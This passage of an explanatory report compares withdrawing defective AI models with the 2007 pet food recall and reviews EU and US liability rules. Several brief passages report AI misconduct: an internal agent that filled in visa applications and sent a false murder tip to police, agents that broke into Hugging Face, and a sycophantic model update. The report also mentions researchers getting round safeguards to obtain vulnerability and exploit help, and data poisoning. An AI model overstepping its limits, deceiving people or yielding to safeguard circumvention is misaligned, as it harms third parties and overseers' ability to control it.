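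The system prompt change on Sunday night was the fastest measure and did not change the model's weights, but it could only have worked for products that used OpenAI's own system prompt. Companies that use a model through OpenAI's API write their own system prompts, so they would have had to find and add a suitable instruction themselves.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The clearest case of a sudden withdrawal affecting other companies' products resulted from a government order rather than a defect. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5.21 pm that Friday, it received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would have to disable the model for all customers. The directive also covered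 Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic supplied to a small number of partners.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this was dangerous. In the company's tests, many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision (Fortune, 2026).

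Anthropic restored access on 1 July. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, puts the interruption at 19 days. Companies that used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer, because Anthropic restored its own services first.

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Menu Foods did much the same on 24 March 2007, when it asked shops to remove safe cans along with bad ones because it couldn't rely on staff to tell them apart. A provider trying to withdraw a faulty model only from medical products would face the same problem, unless it already knew what each customer used the model for.

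One of the products affected was GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that lets users choose among models from several providers. It had added Fable 5 on launch day. GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout Copilot on 12 June and said that other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, were still available. Copilot's users could therefore switch to another model, but a product built only on Fable would have stopped working.

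This was a mild test, however, because Fable had been on sale for only three days. Few companies could have come to depend on it, and most of those that adopted it had been using another model the week before. Suddenly losing a model after a year of use would probably do much more damage.

The restored model was also slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Fable's users get a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8. A lawyer writing for the firm Steptoe found the restored model "even touchier than before", and had already seen it balk at bland questions about drug patents. That is one person's impression, but it fits Anthropic's own warning about harmless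 requests. A brand that had tested its product on Fable in the second week of June would have had good reason to test it again in July.

### Pinned versions

Software developers can often request a hosted model by either a general name or a dated one. A general name, such as "gpt-4o", leads to whichever version the provider currently recommends. A dated name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", always leads to the same weights. Developers call using a dated name "pinning".

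A product pinned to an earlier version of GPT-4o would not have received the sycophantic update. But if the pinned version is itself defective, the product keeps using it until the brand changes the model name in its software or the provider switches that version off. Releasing a corrected model does not withdraw the old one, just as Menu's change of gluten did not remove the food already on shelves.

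Pinning also keeps only the weights unchanged. Providers can still change the servers that run them and the filters around them, so pinning would not have protected a product from Anthropic's three serving faults in 2025 or from Fable's stricter classifier.

Pinned versions also expire. Requests for two older Anthropic models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, were already scheduled to start returning errors on 15 June 2026, three days after the Fable order, according to Claude Marketplaces' *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026), an issue of an unofficial newsletter. A company that switched from Fable to Opus 4 on the day of the order, a Friday, would have lost its fallback on the Monday. Planned retirements do at least give brands regular practice in replacing a model, with time to prepare.

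### Why a better model can make a product worse

Menu could replace ChemNutra's gluten with gluten from another supplier that met the same specification, and the recipe would still work. No specification describes a model's behaviour closely enough to allow the same kind of substitution. A brand usually develops its system prompt by trial and error on one model. If the model ignores an instruction, the developers repeat it or word it more forcefully, and they add examples until the answers are in the format their software requires. Another model may follow the forceful wording too literally, or copy the examples instead of generalising from them.

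Replacing a model could go wrong at the invented pharmacy, where a separate program compares the assistant's doses with a reference table. Suppose the pharmacy switches to a model that makes half as many mistakes, while dose questions remain 10% of its traffic. The old model wrote "2.5 ml", but the new one writes "two and a half millilitres" about half the time. The checking program can't read numbers written as words, so it lets those doses through unchecked.

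| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to dose questions | 1% | 0.5% |
| Doses the checking program can read | 100% | 50% |
| Wrong doses that the program misses | 5% | 52.5% |
| Wrong doses shown per million questions | 50 | about 263 |

The new model is twice as accurate, yet customers see five times as many wrong doses. Once somebody notices the problem, adding one line to the system prompt fixes it. But a company replacing a model in an emergency is likely to test the new model's answers and forget to test the program that checks them.

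Average scores can hide a similar problem. If the old model fails on 40 of a company's 1,000 test cases and the new one fails on 30, the change looks like an improvement. But if only 15 of those 30 are among the original 40, the new model has fixed 25 cases and broken 15 that used to work. Customers who relied on the newly broken cases will consider the replacement defective.

The Claude Marketplaces newsletter lists changes unrelated to answer quality, such as how a new model counts tokens, signals refusals and retains data. A change in token counts alters the bill, and software that doesn't recognise a refusal may treat it as an ordinary answer. GitHub noted that Fable 5, unlike the other Claude models in Copilot, required data retention so that Anthropic could operate its safety classifiers. A company that had promised its customers not to store their conversations could not simply switch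 to it.

Switching models can also raise a brand's costs. Steptoe's newsletter lists Fable at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's Sol at $5 and $30. A product that uses three million input tokens for each million output tokens would pay $80 with Fable and $45 with Sol. A brand forced to switch from Sol to Fable might have to raise its own prices or accept a loss.

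### How long a replacement takes

A company that can already run on two models may need only minutes to switch, but a large organisation may need months. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over how the military could use them. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. A defect was again not the cause, and Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court. The six-month deadline suggests that officials expected replacing the models to take much longer than the few hours Anthropic took to disable Fable, though it doesn't show how long the work actually takes.

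If a widely used model had a serious defect, many companies would look for a replacement in the same week, and the obvious rivals might not have enough computers to serve them all. *AI モデルのコモディティ化は進むのか* (田邉, 2026), a report from the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo on whether AI models are becoming interchangeable, describes the demand for Kimi K3 after Moonshot announced it on 16 July. Demand rose so quickly that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days later. This happened while every competing model was still available, whereas a withdrawal would take a widely used one away.

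The Daiwa report advises Japanese companies to compare several domestic and foreign models and to be able to switch between them. Harvey, a tool for lawyers, already runs a mix of models, according to Steptoe's newsletter. The advice is sound, but following it costs money, because a backup is only useful if the company keeps a prompt and a set of tests for it and repeats the tests when either model changes. An older model from the same provider is the easiest substitute, and it was enough for Copilot's users in June, but it would be a poor one if the fault came from training data that both models shared.

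For some products, it may be better to keep using a faulty model for a while. In the pharmacy example, customers would have been safer with the old model until someone had repaired the checking program. Pet owners rarely faced this choice, since they could buy another food the same day.

### Copies that nobody can collect

None of the measures described so far would work for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The developer can take down its own download page and ask others to delete their copies, but it can't switch off a model on somebody else's computer.

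Deleting a published model doesn't remove the copies that other people have downloaded. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published the language model WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later because the team had missed a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the model and soon uploaded it again, and hosting services offered access to it long afterwards. Nobody had shown that the model was dangerous, but the copies would have been just as hard to remove if the test had revealed a serious fault.

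In August 2024 the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its page on Hugging Face without public explanation. Researchers at Stanford had reported the previous December that the image collection used to train the model contained links to images of child abuse, which may have been the reason. Copies remained available to anyone online, including on Hugging Face itself. Programs that automatically fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until their developers pointed them to one of the copies.

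Even a cooperative user may not realise that a withdrawal applies to them. If DeepSeek withdrew V3, a company using Rakuten AI 3.0 would have no reason to act, because Rakuten's description of that model doesn't mention DeepSeek. If IBM removed its Granite model from Hugging Face, the well over a hundred models derived from it would remain there.

The newest models are somewhat easier to withdraw because they are so large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even with each one rounded to half a byte, the file would be 1.4 terabytes, and running it requires expensive equipment. Most businesses will probably rent it from a hosting company. If Moonshot found a dangerous fault and persuaded the largest hosts to drop the model, that might end most ordinary use, but it would not stop a determined group with its own machines.

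Moonshot also waited until 27 July, 11 days after announcing Kimi K3, to publish the weights. Until then, customers could use the model only as a hosted service, so Moonshot could still have withdrawn it completely. A delay like this gives users a chance to find faults that the developer's tests missed. Eleven days would have been enough to catch GPT-4o's sycophancy, which became obvious over a weekend, but not the first of Anthropic's serving faults in 2025, which lasted a month before the company began to fix it.

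Permanence is also the main reason some companies prefer open weights. An order like the one that stopped Fable 5 could not have switched off a model a business was running on its own computers. Such a business does not risk losing its model overnight to such an order, but it becomes responsible for noticing warnings about the model and acting on them.

### What the product leaves behind

A recall can also miss things that others have made from the product. Some of the contaminated pet food had gone into feed for pigs and chickens. At a briefing on 3 May 2007, officials estimated that about 2.7 million chickens from 30 Indiana farms had already gone to slaughter in March (USDA, 2007), so removing pet food from stores could not recover them.

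The FDA's David Acheson considered the danger to people extremely low because the melamine was diluted at each step. It made up 5% to 8% of the gluten, gluten was one ingredient of the pet food, pet food was a small part of the animals' feed, and people eat many things besides pork and chicken.

A model's answers can outlast it in the same way, because other companies may already have used them as training data. OpenAI's goblins, for example, got into GPT-5.5 through its training examples. Dilution is less reassuring here than it was with chickens, because Souly and colleagues needed no more documents to poison a large model than a small one. They designed those documents to do harm, and ordinary bad answers would presumably need to be far more numerous. But a provider that withdraws a model should also find out which of its other models were trained on the withdrawn model's answers.

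## Who has to report, recall and pay?

No law compelled Menu Foods to recall its pet food in March 2007; the FDA could only request a recall. The agency can now order one, and a company that discovers dangerous food must report it within 24 hours. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand that a provider withdraw a base AI model. American law gives no agency a comparable power over a defective model, so people harmed by one must rely mainly on the courts.

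### The FDA's powers before and after 2007

If a company refused to recall contaminated pet food in 2007, the FDA could publicise the danger or go to court. *See Spot Eat, See Spot Die* (Paulman, 2008) shows how weak this position was with the example of a peanut butter plant in Georgia. FDA inspectors looked into reports of salmonella there in 2005, but the managers refused to hand over documents and the inspectors left. The following year, contaminated peanut butter made about 400 people ill in 44 states.

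Congress responded to the pet food recall within six months. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007 required the FDA to set standards for pet food, build an early warning system and publish searchable recall lists. It also created the Reportable Food Registry, where a company must file a report within 24 hours of finding a reasonable probability that its food will cause serious illness or death in people or animals. The FDA can then require the company to notify the business that supplied the food and the businesses that received it. A company doesn't have to report a problem if it caused the problem itself, found it before the food went to anyone else, and corrected it.

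These notices up and down the supply chain would have been useful in 2007. Menu stopped using ChemNutra's gluten on 6 March, and Paulman writes that ChemNutra quarantined its stock on 8 March. She says ChemNutra had learned the gluten was contaminated, but it can only have suspected this, because no laboratory had found melamine yet. The other manufacturers that had bought the gluten kept selling food made with it for weeks. According to Truth About Pet Food's *A Day to Never Forget* (2019), Hill's recalled a dry food on 30 March, Del Monte recalled its treats on 31 March and Sunshine Mills recalled its treats on 5 April. Under the 2007 law, the FDA could have required Menu to warn ChemNutra and ChemNutra to warn the others.

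The time this would have saved depends on when Menu's suspicion became a "reasonable probability". On 9 March gluten was one of seven suspect ingredients, and Menu's lawyers could fairly have advised waiting. By the day of the recall, waiting would have been much harder to defend, so the other manufacturers might have heard of the suspicion roughly two weeks before they acted.

The Food Safety Modernization Act gave the FDA the power to order food recalls in January 2011. The FDA may use it when food is probably adulterated or contains an undeclared allergen, and is likely to cause serious harm. It must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. Food Safety News' *FDA chasing after voluntary recalls, but doesn’t often take mandatory route* reported seven years later that the FDA had used the power only twice, including a 2013 case over pet treats from a Colorado company.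 Both companies complied before the FDA had to issue a final order. The FDA issued its first final order in April 2018, for products made from the herb kratom.

Delays in voluntary recalls suggest that the threat of an order, which the FDA rarely issues, isn't enough to make companies act quickly. Auditors examined 30 voluntary recalls from 2012 to 2015 and found that companies took between 9 and 303 days to recall food after the FDA learned of the hazard, with a median of 29. Menu took one day, so a power to order recalls would not have brought its first announcement forward, though it might have helped the FDA insist on the checks in shops that Menu mostly didn't make.

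### Pet food standards that never arrived

Congress gave the FDA until September 2009 to issue three sets of rules, on pet food ingredients, processing and labels. Truth About Pet Food reports that the agency went years past the deadline, and that in 2018 Congress removed the requirement through an amendment by Senator Rand Paul. The article says the amendment removed all three requirements, but a reader's summary of the amendment, posted below the article, mentions only the ingredient standards. The summary is probably right. It attributes the change to a conflict with existing food law and uncertainty about the role of the association of state feed officials, which writes model rules for pet food.

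Ingredient standards bear most directly on the 2007 fraud. But the powder had passed Menu's specification on paper, so a federal definition of gluten would have helped only if it had come with a better test than measuring nitrogen.

Other parts of the law fared better. Food Safety Magazine's *FSM Scoop* (2016) describes PETNet, a system federal and state agencies use to tell one another about pet food incidents. The 2011 Act also led to rules that require makers of animal food to analyse hazards and control them in advance, which covers some of what the missing processing standards would have done.

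### Who paid for the bad gluten?

The insurance broker Aon estimated that the recall cost Menu $42 million, excluding lost sales, according to Food Safety Magazine. That is about 70 cents for each of 60 million containers.

Pet owners filed more than a hundred lawsuits, which the courts combined in New Jersey. In 2008 a judge approved a settlement with Menu, ChemNutra and many of the brands and shops. It created a $24 million fund, on top of about $8 million that companies had already paid to owners. Owners could claim the full cost of vets' bills and of the animal itself if they had receipts, or up to $900 if they didn't. They received nothing for grief, since American law generally treats a pet as property.

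Payment took three more years. Some owners appealed, partly because the settlement set aside only $250,000 to refund owners for food that had not harmed their pets. In 2010 the appeals court sent that part back to the judge to reconsider. Owners received $12.4 million in 2011, over four years after the recall. The fund also had to cover legal fees and administrative costs, and anything left over was to go to animal charities.

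Menu sued ChemNutra over the gluten. A suit like this can recover only what the supplier is able to pay, and Menu's losses from the recall were about 50 times what ChemNutra had charged for all the gluten it imported.

In February 2008, the FDA announced the indictment of two Chinese nationals and their businesses, along with ChemNutra and its chief executive. The two Chinese nationals were out of prosecutors' reach because the United States has no extradition treaty with China. ChemNutra's owners pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours, distributing adulterated food and selling misbranded food, and received three years' probation. Truth About Pet Food puts the fines at $35,000, or about 4% of what ChemNutra had charged for the gluten. These offences don't require prosecutors to prove that a seller knew the food was bad, which may help explain why the sentence looks light for thousands of dead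 animals. In pleading guilty, the owners did not admit knowing about the melamine.

Simmons Foods, an Arkansas company, bought Menu in 2010. Companies that had themselves been deceived had provided most of the money for pet owners, because they were the ones that had the means to pay and that an American court could force to pay.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has the most detailed rules on who owes what to whom when one company builds on another's model. The AI Act of 2024 calls a base model a "general-purpose AI model" and a product built on it an "AI system". The Act applies to any company that puts either on the European market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Five of its articles matter most for a shared defect.

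| Article | What it requires or allows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | Providers of base models must document them for companies that build on them | August 2025 (August 2027 for older models) |
| 55 | Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| 25 | A company that rebrands or substantially changes a high-risk system takes over its maker's duties | December 2027 or August 2028 |
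| 73 | Makers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents | August 2026, but see below |
| 93 | The Commission may demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | August 2026 |

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a model's provider to give downstream companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties, and to keep that information up to date. An annex lists the minimum, including the model's intended tasks, licence, input and output formats, and the kind of data used in training. A newly discovered flaw would arguably count as a limitation, but the article sets no deadline for disclosing it. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless they belong to the most powerful class, which the Act presumes to include models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The duty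 is owed only to companies that build on the model, so users may still not learn whose model a product uses.

**When a brand becomes a provider.** The Act's definition of a provider, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75* reproduces, covers anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service "under its own name or trademark". A bank with its own branded assistant is therefore the provider of that system, though another company is the provider of the model. The bank can also become responsible for the model itself by retraining it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. By Cursor's own figures, the retraining behind Composer 2 used about nine times the threshold. A brand that adds only a system prompt or a little fine-tuning stays far below it.

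Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company takes on the full duties of a provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, or changes a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes so. The original maker has to cooperate with that company, unless the maker had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one.

Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises base models. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health and serious damage to property. A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Article 73 requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days.

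Neither article provides for notices up and down the supply chain, as the food registry does. A provider can comply by telling the AI Office about a flaw without telling the hundred brands that use the model. The AI Office could pass on the warning, but it would need to know who those brands are.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider doesn't comply, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can test the model itself first. Its procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026, let it request access through the provider's interface or to the source code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These powers are four months old, too new to judge by their record. Withdrawing an open-weight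 model also wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. Most duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk but not Article 73, so Article 73 may have little to apply to before the end of 2027.

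The amendment also changed who supervises whom. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office generally supervises a product when the same company, or another in its group, made both the product and the model, as with ChatGPT. The office can have that product withdrawn or recalled. When a brand builds on another company's model, national authorities normally supervise the product while the Commission supervises the model. Supervision is therefore more divided for these products, which are the most likely to hide a shared fault. A fault that appears in a French tutoring app and a Polish bank's assistant would start out as two national cases.

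### Europe's new product liability rules

The AI Act deals with regulators and fines, and does little to compensate people who have been hurt. A separate Product Liability Directive covers compensation, for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

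Lawyers argued about whether software counted as a product under the old directive, which dated from 1985. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server. Three of its rules matter most for shared models.

- A company that puts its own name or trademark on a product, and so presents itself as the manufacturer, is liable as the manufacturer.
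- The maker of a defective component is liable as well, if the component made the product defective. Software can be a component.
- When several companies are liable, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them and leave them to argue about shares.

If rules like these had applied to the 2007 recall, a pet owner could have made a claim against Menu, ChemNutra or the supermarket whose name was on the can.

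The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume this when a defect is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. This matters for a learned fault, which even experts with access to the model's weights may fail to find.

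But a maker still escapes liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A provider could point to the experiments on hidden triggers and argue that no known test would have found the fault in its model. Member states are allowed to abolish this defence, so liability could differ between countries. A component maker also escapes liability if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer.

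The directive covers death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover a job applicant whom software wrongly rejected. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to bring claims over such harms under national law, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gap with the Italian MEP Brando Benifei, who wants a new law and describes how hard it is to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain.

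*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check for themselves, but the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google’s business activities". The ruling should worry any brand that hopes to blame its AI model for errors. However, Google had supplied both the model and the product, so the court did not have to divide the blame between two companies.

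### State laws and federal bills in the United States

American AI statutes mostly require large developers to disclose information. State legislators moved from liability towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours.

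Both laws are about catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, through means such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. The harm must also come from a "single incident", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A fault like the one in the pet food would not qualify, even if the victims were people, unless a court counted thousands of separate poisonings as one incident.

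A less prominent California law, AB 316, may matter more to an injured user. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

The three main proposals now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, though none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. An earlier draft federal bill could have displaced several of the state laws, including three on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (June 2026).

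| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Release of a model | Must meet federal standards; the Commerce Secretary can block it | Needs approval in advance | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

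Any of the three would give the government a power over models somewhat like the one the FDA gained over food in 2011. The government could also use it before a model is released, when there are no copies to collect. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as it became law, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. It would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

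The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This clearly fits an agent that breaks into another company's server, but much less so a wrong answer to a paying customer, because the customer isn't a third party and an answer may not be an "action". Trahan has proposed a separate CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

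The White House has also imposed a reporting duty. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. The company told the governments involved months after the events, apparently because it had only just found them in its logs. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House then ordered leading AI companies to disclose all such incidents immediately and to help repair any damage. The White House can issue an order like this faster than Congress can pass a statute, as it did with the order that stopped Fable 5, but a later administration can also drop it quickly.

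### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A lawsuit over a teenager's death is the closest an American court has come to ruling on a base model as a defective component. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

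The founders of the company that ran the app had worked on language models at Google before leaving to start it. In 2024 Google hired them back and paid for a licence to the company's technology. Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component because the model in the app grew out of Google's work. Google replied that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed the app.

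American law gives a claimant two main ways to hold a component supplier liable. The claimant can show that the component itself was defective, or that the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product and that this made the product defective. A company that sells a sound component and has no say in the product's design is usually not liable, even if the finished product is dangerous.

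In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead, including the component claim against Google. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. She was ruling only on whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

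The case is therefore a weak precedent, although it will encourage other claimants to name the provider. Google's alleged role was also unusually close. A provider that rents the same model to thousands of companies through a standard contract has little part in designing their products, so a claimant would probably have to prove a defect in the model itself. Kahn's newsletter noted in October 2026 that Character.AI, the brand in this case, had filed for bankruptcy. Families who sue it from now on may find that the company closest to the harm can't pay damages, as Menu presumably did with ChemNutra.

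### Should providers pay even if they were careful?

American law already applies strict liability to some defects. If a product leaves the factory different from its design, like pet food with melamine in it, the manufacturer is liable no matter how careful it was. If the design itself is bad, in many states the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is much closer to proving carelessness.

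Under this scheme, a learned fault resembles contamination because the provider never intended it, but it also resembles a design defect because every copy of the model has it. Menu's customers never had to show how the company could have made better food. If courts treat a learned fault as a design defect, an injured user would have to show how the provider could have trained a better model, despite knowing far less about the training than the provider does.

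Supporters of strict liability want to remove that burden. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that it would shift risk from society to the companies that expect to earn the revenue. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) proposes using an existing doctrine for activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out. The standard example is blasting with dynamite. Porcaro wrote after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and after Reuters reported that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. His argument is strong for agents that attack strangers' computers but weaker for a misplaced decimal point, which better testing could probably have caught.

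Another argument for holding the provider liable is that it can often prevent the harm most cheaply. In an invented example, a flaw would do $50,000 of harm through each of 100 brands, or $5 million in all. The provider could repair the model for $1 million, or each brand could stop the harm with a $30,000 filter. If only the brands were liable, each would buy a filter, for a total of $3 million, whereas a liable provider would make the $1 million repair.

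If only ten brands in the same example get the sort of question that triggers the flaw, the harm is $500,000, a repair still costs $1 million, and ten filters cost $300,000. Filters are then the cheapest solution, but if the provider bears all the liability, the brands have no reason to buy them, and the provider would pay the $500,000 rather than make the repair. Making both liable, as the EU does, is a reasonable compromise, because the provider and the brand can then agree on the cheaper solution. It works less well when the brand is small and has to accept the provider's standard terms.

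Kahn lists three drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. The concern about open weights is the most serious. Moonshot can't monitor or recall a downloaded copy of Kimi and may earn nothing from it, so it might stop publishing weights if it were liable for everything people built with them. Competition with customers is plausible too, since a provider that must pay for a brand's mistakes has a reason to sell the finished product itself and control how people use it. Whether strict liability would work depends largely on whether developers can pay the damages. A developer facing damages larger than its total assets has no more to lose from a disaster ten times as bad, unless the law also makes it buy insurance.

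The case for strict liability seems good where a company rents out a hosted model, because the company controls the model, profits from each use and can switch it off. The case is much weaker for weights that someone gives away.

### A wrong dose in Europe and in America

To see how these rules fit together, suppose the assistant in the invented parenting app from earlier misplaces a decimal point, a parent gives a child ten times the right dose, and the child spends a week in hospital. The fault lies in the weights of a hosted model, to which the app company added only a system prompt. The family's losses are $300,000. The model provider's standard contract limits its liability to the app company to a year's fees, which are $40,000.

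In the EU, if both companies put their products on the market after 9 December 2026, the family can sue the app company as the manufacturer and the provider as the maker of a defective component. The family can collect the full $300,000 from either company, and no contract between the two can reduce that amount. If the app company pays, it can try to recover the money from the provider, but the $40,000 limit may well be enforceable between businesses, which would leave the app company with a loss of $260,000. If the provider pays, it may claim a share back by arguing that a sensibly designed app would have checked its doses.

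In the United States the family would sue under state law. It would have a fairly straightforward claim that the app company was negligent in offering doses without a check. It could also bring a product liability claim, but courts differ on whether an app is a product. The provider would be harder to hold liable. It took no part in designing the app, so the family would have to show that the model itself was defective, and the provider would answer that its terms told customers to verify medical answers. The family could therefore recover much less than $300,000 if the app company had no money or insurance.

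| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| App company | Liable without proof of carelessness | Liable if negligent, and perhaps under product law |
| Provider | Liable for a defective component | Uncertain |
| Duty to report the case | The provider's, if its model is in the most powerful class | Probably none under the state AI laws |
| Explicit duty to warn other brands | None | None |
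| Who could have the model withdrawn | The Commission | No agency with a specific power over defects |

The pharmacy chain in the same example runs its assistant on the same model. Under either system, the provider could settle with the family and the pharmacy might never hear about it.

If the model is open-weight, the app company might be the only company liable in Europe, because the directive exempts free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. The exemption would probably not apply if the developer supplied the model through a paid arrangement, as Moonshot apparently did with Cursor through Fireworks.
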